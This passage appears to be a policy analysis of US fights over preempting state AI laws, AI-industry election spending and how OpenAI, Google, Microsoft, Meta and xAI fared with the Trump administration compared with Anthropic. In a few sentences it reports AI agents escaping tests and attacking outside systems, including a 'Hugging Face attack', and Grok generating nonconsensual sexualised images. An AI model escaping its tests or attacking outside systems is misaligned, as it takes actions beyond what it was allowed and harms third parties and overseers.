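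Before Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia also announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. The Action Plan had recommended exploring such checks sixteen months earlier.

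## What opposing or supporting preemption achieved

Anthropic mostly lost when it opposed the president on chip exports, but its side has mostly won so far in opposing him on state AI laws. Like Trump, OpenAI, Google and several trade groups wanted Congress to override at least some of those laws, but Congress had passed none of the proposals by early December 2026. Governors, state legislators, members of Congress from both parties and many voters also resisted preemption, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic contributed.

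| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Company positions | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, mid-2025 | States that enforced AI laws would lose federal funding | Anthropic opposed it; OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption in March | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365, 11 December 2025 | Federal lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money | The technology industry welcomed it | In force, but untested in court |
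| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | Congress would void laws that impose "undue burdens" | A technology trade group welcomed it | No law |
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June 2026 | A three-year freeze on laws about how developers build models | Two trade groups supported it; Anthropic set conditions for any preemption | Its sponsors split it up and rewrote the safety rules |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | No AI developer among the supporters its Democratic sponsor quoted | In committee |
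| Revised FRONTIER Act, 19 November 2026 | Only weaker state laws would give way | Anthropic wanted states mostly free to go further | Full text unpublished |

### The ban on state laws fails twice

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the Senate's attempt at a ten-year moratorium. It would have taken funding from states that enforced AI rules, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against preemption. Ninety-nine senators voted for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that deleted the moratorium.

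Blackburn needed at most 51 votes and had 48 to spare, so Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium cannot have decided the result. The margin probably exaggerates how hopeless the moratorium was, because senators often join the winning side once it is clear. A company's arguments might have mattered earlier, while senators were still deciding, but they were hearing the same arguments from many other people. In May, more than 30 California legislators from both parties had written to congressional leaders to object to the House version, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025).

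The vote is better evidence about the companies that supported preemption. OpenAI and Google had asked for it four months earlier, and the president agreed with them, but the Senate still did not pass it, even though his own party controlled the chamber.

In September Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead". Its supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump signed his executive order that December.

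### Pressure on individual states

The technology industry welcomed the order, which threatened federal lawsuits, while Democrats and some Trump supporters objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a second approach, a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as already overridden wherever they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By late November no court had ruled on either approach, but the administration had already had some success without a ruling.

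The push for preemption had its clearest success in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". xAI got the weaker law it wanted, but the lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since Colorado's legislators may have had their own doubts about the original act.

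In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop an AI safety bill. HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue of at least $500 million would have had to publish safety plans. The bill also required safety incidents to be reported to the state within 15 days and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill died in the senate.

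Fiefia did not suffer for it politically. In June he won the Republican primary for state senate with 69.5 percent of the vote, beating the incumbent, Dan McCay. Primary voters care about many things, so the result does not show that they liked HB 286, but it does show that a Republican in a conservative state could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary for higher office. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

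Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law, SB 5, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked him to veto it. That defeat helps explain why the industry wants preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company that fights these bills one at a time has to win in many states, and a single loss in a large state may force it to change its product everywhere.

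The industry also has a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, told a Washington panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is less persuasive, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster AI adoption.

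### State laws became the model for federal ones

California, New York and Illinois passed laws aimed specifically at frontier models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported the recent state laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices publicly. Its competitors were less enthusiastic, but they did not treat California's law, SB 53, as a disaster. According to a letter opposing Trump's planned order (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025), OpenAI called SB 53 "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and Meta was among the companies that thought the law pointed in the right direction.

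OpenAI's phrase is compatible with wanting preemption. A company can accept a state law in the hope that Congress will copy it and then stop other states from adding to it. Something close to that happened in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan's Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)|

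 explains that the draft would "elevate" the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards.

Anthropic's best claim to influence over preemption is its support for SB 53. That support helped establish a state law that federal legislators then used as a starting point, even though Congress had shown little interest in such rules in 2025. But California's Democratic legislature and governor might have enacted SB 53 without Anthropic.

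### The three-year freeze and the FRONTIER Act

The White House had published its own framework in March, before the June draft. In it, the White House opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI broadly and asked Congress to void state laws that impose "undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States could still enforce general laws, protect children and decide where to allow data centres. Just Security objected that "undue burden" has no established meaning in federal preemption law, so companies and states would have to wait for judges to define it.

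Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, was by then sponsoring preemption herself, so she had evidently not objected to preemption as such. According to a summary from her office, her bill would override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but also require the largest developers to write safety protocols and publish transparency reports.

Obernolte and Trahan offered a similar trade. Their draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, hire licensed auditors every six months, and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years, ten times its current rate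 of funding.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, criticised the preemption clause, and the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

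A week after the draft appeared, Anthropic published its own terms for preemption. Amodei wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's proposal. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) would limit preemption to particular functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators, and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) noted that the company would need Trump's support to get its proposals enacted.

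Meanwhile, Trahan faced pressure at home. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), a coalition of Massachusetts groups asked her to reconsider on 17 June, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze the day before. Seven weeks after releasing the draft, she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause covered only transparency, audits and incident reporting.

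The new bill was closer to what Anthropic had asked for, but also to what many other critics had asked for. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quoted nine organisations praising the bill, none of them an AI developer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Legislators have a strong reason to change a bill when their own constituents complain about it, and Anthropic's framework can have been only one of several reasons for the changes.

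The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause has no end date and would take effect at once, whereas the June freeze would have expired after three years, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group warned that the private auditors meant to oversee the companies would take years to establish. States could therefore lose the power to add rules long before the federal replacement worked.

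### Anthropic's own draft bill

In October 2026 someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. This put the company "on the defensive", according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Some of the strongest criticism came from people who wanted stricter regulation and had expected Anthropic to agree with them.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces. He said federal standards made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents, two subjects that SB 53 already covered. States would keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and people could still sue under state common law. Cimino also said that some members of Congress would not pass an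 AI law unless it constrained regulation, so Anthropic had to offer them something.

Mowshowitz judged the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act and asked why Anthropic would accept that bill's central compromise when Democrats were about to win at least the House. He also thought the draft's threshold for catastrophe, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, was too high, because the Hugging Face attack had caused neither. Cimino replied to such complaints that the threshold came from California law, and that the draft separately required developers to report a model that broke out and reached outside systems. But preemption is risky even under a good law, because if Congress copies one state's threshold and stops every state from changing it, only Congress can correct a mistake.

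Cimino promised to revise the preemption clause so that states would clearly keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's clause into a floor that state laws could exceed. According to Lau and colleagues, her revision would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and Obernolte had not agreed to it. Amodei published his essay defending stronger state laws eleven days after Trahan's proposal.

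Anthropic had consistently opposed broad preemption without a federal standard. But in October it was willing to concede more in exchange for a standard than Trahan was in November. She supported making the federal standard a floor before Anthropic did, so the company's influence is a poor explanation for her change of mind.

### The political money

Companies and their executives also tried to influence congressional elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The best-known AI super PAC, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It supports a single national framework for AI, which was also the White House's aim.

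Leading the Future says its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without naming its donors.

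Public First, which Carson founded with former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, is on the other side. Its Public First Action had raised $80 million before the election, half of it (about $40 million) from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic gave corporate money, while OpenAI's Brockman and his wife gave their own.

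Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state AI regulation (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta put $65 million into its political effort and then took back $25 million, according to a New York Times reporter whom Mowshowitz quotes. That left $40 million, about as much as Anthropic had given Public First Action.

Anthropic also has an employee-funded committee, and in October 2026 the company was hiring someone to run a programme for the 2028 presidential election. The programme is meant to teach candidates of both parties about AI policy "on equal terms", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability thought it was an attempt at "shaping or staving off" regulation. Either way, the programme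 lets Anthropic seek influence without depending on the current president.

### What the money bought

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, this difference is weak evidence of which group was more effective, and results in contested races are a better measure.

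| Race | Money against stricter AI rules | Money for stricter AI rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York House seat, Democratic primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Over $4 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | None reported | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st House district | Over $500,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Over $1 million against Flint | Flint lost |
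| North Carolina's 1st House district | Over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican | None reported | Buckhout lost |
| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | None reported | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California House seat | None reported | $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |

Bores had written New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for frontier developers. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Leading the Future's first attack on Bores seemed to help his campaign, because it let him present himself as the candidate the industry feared. He lost the June primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him.

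The victory also lost Leading the Future some funding. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Pressure from OpenAI's own staff thus reduced the money available to the administration's side of the argument.

According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), two linked groups put $4.8 million into Graham's campaign in South Carolina in its final weeks. She lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, narrowly won her primary against a progressive challenger, and her race is where outside money could most plausibly have made a difference. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI act, also won House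 seats with Public First's support.

Leading the Future's support for candidates did not guarantee their votes. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The money may have had more effect on legislators who were never attacked, though election results would show little of that influence. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, thought the aim was to intimidate members into "not sticking their necks out", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

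National politics probably mattered more than either group's spending. Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races without AI money. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as the two AI groups combined. He spent about half of it supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won most of the statewide races.

### Preemption after the November elections

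Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their choice, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. The vote was not necessarily about state laws. Many voters were angry about data centres near their homes, which is a different concern from the catastrophic risks Anthropic warns about. But the result makes it riskier for politicians to be seen doing the AI industry a favour.

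A broad ban on state laws now has little chance in the House, where Hakeem Jeffries is due to become speaker in January. Passing a federal minimum would still be difficult. Supporters need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so they would need four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. They would also need Trump's signature, and he called for a "minimally burdensome" standard in his March framework. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including those of up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

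None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one, Butler did not expect a bill to be signed, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

If Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force. There may soon be more of them, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. The administration can still sue states and write letters to Republican legislators, which worked better in 2026 than its proposals to Congress. Deadlock would preserve the state rules Anthropic defended but would not create the federal power to block dangerous models, which it also wants. To get that power, Anthropic now has to help pass a bill rather than just stop one, as opponents of preemption had to, and it will need votes from the president's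 party and probably the president's support.

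## What OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI received

Anthropic's five main competitors mostly wanted state AI laws blocked, and Congress has not done that. They gave the president money, software and public support, usually more than Anthropic did. If accommodation works, they should have gained something that Anthropic has not.

The most convincing evidence that accommodation helped would be a benefit that only one firm received, soon after it had pleased the White House. When Anthropic and its friendlier competitors all receive the same benefit, differences in how they treated the president can't explain it. Other benefits, such as faster permits, would probably have come anyway.

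### Benefits the whole industry shared

Anthropic's $1 offer to federal agencies was typical. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration announced agreements with all six companies. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT, Google charged 47 cents for Gemini, and xAI charged 42 cents for Grok. Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant free for up to a year to agencies that already bought its most expensive office package. Meta's Llama models were already free. These prices favoured the government, and the companies presumably hoped to charge it more later.

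One of the orders Trump signed alongside the Action Plan requires all models sold to the government, including those from companies on good terms with the White House, to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned that developers would have to adjust their guardrails to comply.

Anyone building data centres on a large enough scale was also eligible for faster permits. The Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science at the Energy Department's laboratories, was open to multiple companies too. Two dozen firms, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, had joined or expressed interest by December 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Google Among 24 Firms Joining US AI ‘Genesis Mission’*.

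The competitors got a change in chip export policy that Anthropic had argued against. In his last days in office, Biden issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries. Anthropic wanted the rule tightened. Trump instead rescinded it in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect (The Hill, *US-China race takes center stage as Trump defines AI policy*). This helped Microsoft and Google, which sell cloud computing abroad. But Trump was already undoing Biden's AI policies and needed little persuading to rescind this one.

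The companies may still have won these policies together. Trump barely mentioned AI during his 2024 campaign, yet the day after his inauguration he stood beside Altman at the announcement of a $500 billion investment. In *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025), an administration official says the president's interest grew when he saw that AI companies could raise far more than the $5 billion or $10 billion a big car company might promise. If the official is right, the industry influenced policy, but the size of its spending mattered more than anyone's compliments, and Anthropic benefited along with the other companies.

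### OpenAI

Among OpenAI's leaders, Brockman donated millions of dollars to support Trump, and *Tech Titans Face Congressional Scrutiny After Political Donations*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, lists Altman as a donor to the inauguration fund. The company also praised the Action Plan and replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon.

The Pentagon agreement is the best candidate for a benefit specific to OpenAI. But the Pentagon needed a new supplier and might well have signed with a company that had never given Trump money, if that company had good enough models and accepted the terms.

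OpenAI did less well when it wanted something the administration had not already planned. It offered to let the government test its models and wanted relief from state laws in return. The government now tests the models, but OpenAI did not get the relief. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee some of the borrowing behind new data centres. Sacks publicly ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place. Friar withdrew the suggestion.

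Sacks's answer fits the bargaining-power view fairly well. OpenAI was friendly, but he thought it was replaceable. The guarantee would also have cost the government significant money, while faster permits cost it very little.

### Google

Google also gave to the inauguration fund, according to HeadTopics. In September 2025 its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account, and most of the money went towards his new White House ballroom. The following spring Google accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

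Google had an unusually strong reason to want the administration's goodwill. In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in online search, and the Justice Department was asking him to break up the company. In March 2025 the department dropped its demand that Google sell its investments in AI companies. This benefited Google specifically, and the timing looks suggestive. But the department said it made the change because forced sales might have unintended effects on the AI market. One of the investments was also a large stake in Anthropic, which had asked to keep Google as an investor.

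The department kept its larger demand, that Google sell the Chrome browser, but Judge Mehta rejected it in September 2025. That ruling was worth far more to Google than any federal contract, but nothing about it suggests that accommodation helped. Mehta ruled against the administration's wishes, almost four weeks before the YouTube settlement.

Google was one of the four companies that received Pentagon contracts in July 2025, along with OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The later classified work went to companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

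### Microsoft

Microsoft mostly offered help with policy. MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*, an opinion piece, says Microsoft backed the moratorium on state AI laws. By December, the company had spent nearly $7.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025). Nvidia spent less than a third of that from 2020 to the summer of 2025 and won a much more contentious decision on the H200.

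In November 2025 Microsoft said that the Commerce Department had licensed it to ship advanced Nvidia chips to its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, with computing power equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. Few other companies had such a licence then. But Microsoft also said that it had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under licences from the Biden administration. Since both administrations approved its exports, the approvals probably had more to do with its security arrangements and large investment in the Emirates than with anything it had done for Trump.

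The administration's treatment of Microsoft in 2026 is more informative. After Microsoft filed its brief for Anthropic and Smith criticised how the administration regulated AI, officials could have retaliated by delaying the company's export licences or moving federal work to a competitor. There is no public sign that they did either. By November Microsoft was reportedly on a list of companies the administration planned to promote abroad.

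Microsoft is hard to punish because so much of the government runs on its software. Its example therefore suggests that a company in a strong position can criticise the administration without suffering much for it. A smaller supplier might have been treated worse. Microsoft was also supporting someone else's refusal while continuing to supply the Pentagon itself.

### Meta

Meta tried harder than most to repair its relationship with Trump. It gave $1 million for his inauguration, hired Dina Powell McCormick, and agreed in January 2025 to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his Facebook and Instagram accounts.

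If Meta was trying to escape the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, it failed. The commission had sued during Trump's first administration to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and it took the case to trial in April 2025. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta that November, and the commission appealed two months later. Under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC has aligned itself with Trump's priorities and mostly gone easier on business, but it still pursued Meta and Amazon, as The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* notes.

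In September 2025, the FTC also ordered several companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how their chatbots might affect children. Anthropic and Microsoft did not receive orders. The orders were for a study with no specific law-enforcement purpose, and the commission presumably chose companies whose chatbots many children used. Still, it did not exempt the companies that had sent executives and money to the inauguration.

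Meta's one distinctive success was the Action Plan's promise to explore a water permit for data centres that Meta had requested. Other developers could also use such a permit, and Meta probably affected the plan's wording more than its aim.

### xAI

Musk gave Trump more than any other technology executive did. He spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign and then ran the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project. In early June 2025 the two men fell out in public over Trump's budget bill. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts.

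On 14 July, less than six weeks later, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In September the General Services Administration announced the 42-cent Grok deal, and by early 2026 xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

xAI did not lose government business that summer, although it should have if the administration simply rewarded friends and punished critics. There are several possible reasons. Procurement officials may have been finishing a process that began before Musk's quarrel with Trump. The government also depended on Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, to carry astronauts, and a real break with him would have been damaging. Musk and Trump later reconciled, so officials who had waited were proved right.

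A comparison with Anthropic suggests another explanation, that officials cared more about control over the product than about courtesy. Musk insulted the president, but xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the administration kept buying from it. Anthropic was mostly polite but refused the terms, and the administration blacklisted it. One case on each side can't prove much, especially since Musk also owns SpaceX, whose rockets the government relies on. If the explanation is right, though, praising the president would do little to make up for refusing the government's terms.

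xAI also benefited when the Justice Department joined the attack on Colorado's AI Act. The department had been looking for state laws to challenge since Trump's order of December 2025, which criticised Colorado's law directly, so it would probably have sued without xAI. The weaker replacement helped every company the old act covered.

Officials may also have spared xAI regulatory action. In January 2026 Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. State attorneys general signalled investigations and the Senate quickly passed a bill for victims, but no federal regulator had officially responded, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Musk's closeness to Trump could explain the silence, but so could ordinary delay, since federal agencies rarely act within a month.

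### Where OpenAI and Anthropic got the same treatment

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best pair to compare because they build similar models but have behaved very differently towards the administration. If conduct decided how officials treat a company, the two should have fared differently. They did at the Pentagon, but elsewhere the administration has often treated them alike.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible harm to consumers. The day before, Brockman and Amodei had signed the voluntary accord at the White House, with Ferguson in attendance. The FTC had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In mid-October *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the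 commission had issued subpoenas, which the FTC confirmed to CBS News.

The FTC asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about their privacy policies. It also planned to seek testimony from their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped tests and attacked outside systems. Those disclosures are an obvious reason to investigate the two together, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the FTC took its early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI's friendlier record with the administration did not keep it out of the inquiry, though officials could still settle with one company on gentler terms than the other.

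On 15 November The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The companies would get faster export licences, government support for their operations abroad and access to federal financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. Google, Meta and xAI were not among the five companies these reports named, but most of the list was still unknown.

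Anthropic was on it while the Pentagon still had a supply-chain designation in force against the company. The Commerce Department was preparing to sell Claude to foreign customers as a trusted American product while the Pentagon was defending its right to call the company a risk. Because the Commerce Department is interested in exports and the Pentagon in control, a company's standing with one may reveal little about its standing with the other.

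A champion would still depend on officials' goodwill. Companies applied in groups, each offering a package of chips, data, models, security and applications, and the Commerce Department had received 78 such applications by July. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value had to come from American manufacturing, and the models had to come from majority-American-owned companies. But the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin found no clearly defined scoring criteria and thought the choice would rest largely with the department. Each sale would also need its own authorisation, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos nombrará “campeones nacionales” de la IA* (2026). A company whose foreign business relied on quick approvals would have a new reason not to annoy the officials who granted them.

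Trump has also raised the possibility of the government owning part of OpenAI and Anthropic. When TIME asked him about this in October 2026, he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had been much keener on the idea than Anthropic. Altman suggested government stakes in leading AI companies to the administration in early 2025, according to a source in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary). In July 2026 there were reports that OpenAI had discussed a 5 percent stake, while a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

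Altman made his suggestion more than a year before Trump spoke about it publicly in June 2026, so it could count as influence if the government ever acts on it. But Trump had other examples to follow. The government had put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9 percent of its shares under a 2025 agreement, and it had invested in nearly a dozen companies since Trump returned to office. Senator Bernie Sanders was also proposing that leading AI companies hand over half their stock.

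A government stake would be an odd reward for OpenAI. At the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in the autumn, 5 percent would be worth $70 billion, or 350 times the maximum value of its first Pentagon contract. If OpenAI donated the shares, the gift would be by far the largest described here. If the government bought them, OpenAI would get money and a shareholder that also regulates it. The Intel agreement gave officials no seat on the board, but a government that owns part of a developer loses money when it delays one of that developer's models. Safety advocates have reason to worry about that conflict of interest, whichever company is involved.

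### What Democrats have promised to investigate

Democrats take control of congressional committees on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas. Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, posted "Lawyer up" on election night. Jamie Raskin, the incoming chairman of the Judiciary Committee, promised hearings on "quid pro quo corruption". Two people familiar with the plans told The Washington Post that their early targets include Apple, Meta and Musk's companies (*Corporate America Courted Trump. Now a Blitz of Investigations Is Coming*, 2026).

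Semafor's *Democrats weigh how harshly to go after firms courted by Trump* reported that Garcia was already talking in February 2026 about investigating corporations he thought were enabling Trump's corruption. Members of Congress had begun asking about corporate gifts to the White House ballroom by the end of 2025, according to MoFo's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly*. The White House's list of ballroom donors included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

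Companies may also be investigated over the administration's actions. *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*, in The National Law Review, notes that if officials refuse to provide documents or witnesses, investigators may turn to private firms, for which refusing is riskier. It expects companies that gave to the inauguration or to White House renovations to face questions, particularly if they later received favourable treatment. A donor might have to explain a benefit that it would have received without donating.

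Musk looks the most exposed. The Post reports that House Democrats are preparing to investigate the use of Grok in planning the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Barrientos writes in *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath* that they also want to examine Musk's federal contracts and his time running the cost-cutting project. His election spending did not save the Republican majorities that might have protected him, and law firms are competing to represent him.

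The planned questions for the other companies have less to do with Trump. Democrats want to know why Meta asked local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements about data centres. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that on 30 November, 37 House Democrats asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate Google's plan to block schools from its search engine if they disable AI for students. Both companies might have faced these questions even if they had spent two years criticising the president.

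Anthropic won't escape scrutiny either. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups have also signalled an interest in how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Anthropic has had several. But its lawsuit against the administration should make it harder to accuse the company of buying favours. Microsoft may get some of the same protection from its brief, despite its ballroom donation.

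How much any of this will hurt the companies is uncertain. After Democrats won the House in 2018, they argued among themselves about how far to take their investigations while also trying to pass laws, and Semafor wrote that this could happen again. Hearings can embarrass a company without changing what it is allowed to do. So far the effects have been legal fees and nervous investors. Some venture capitalists have told start-ups to finish raising money before the end of the year, in case hearings or cuts to Pentagon spending make funding scarce.

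The table compares the six companies. "Common" benefits were open to several companies, though sometimes only to those that accepted the government's terms.

| Company | What it gave | Specific to the firm | Common to the industry | Likely anyway | Costs so far or in prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leaders' donations; praise; military work on the Pentagon's terms | Took Anthropic's place at the Pentagon | $1 federal sales deal; place on the planned champions list | Faster data-centre permits | FTC subpoena; limited release of GPT-5.6; possible government stake |
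| Google | Inauguration and ballroom money; classified work without a veto | Justice Department stopped seeking the sale of its AI investments | 47-cent federal sales deal; Pentagon contracts | End of the chip diffusion rule; faster permits | House Democrats' call for an investigation over schools |
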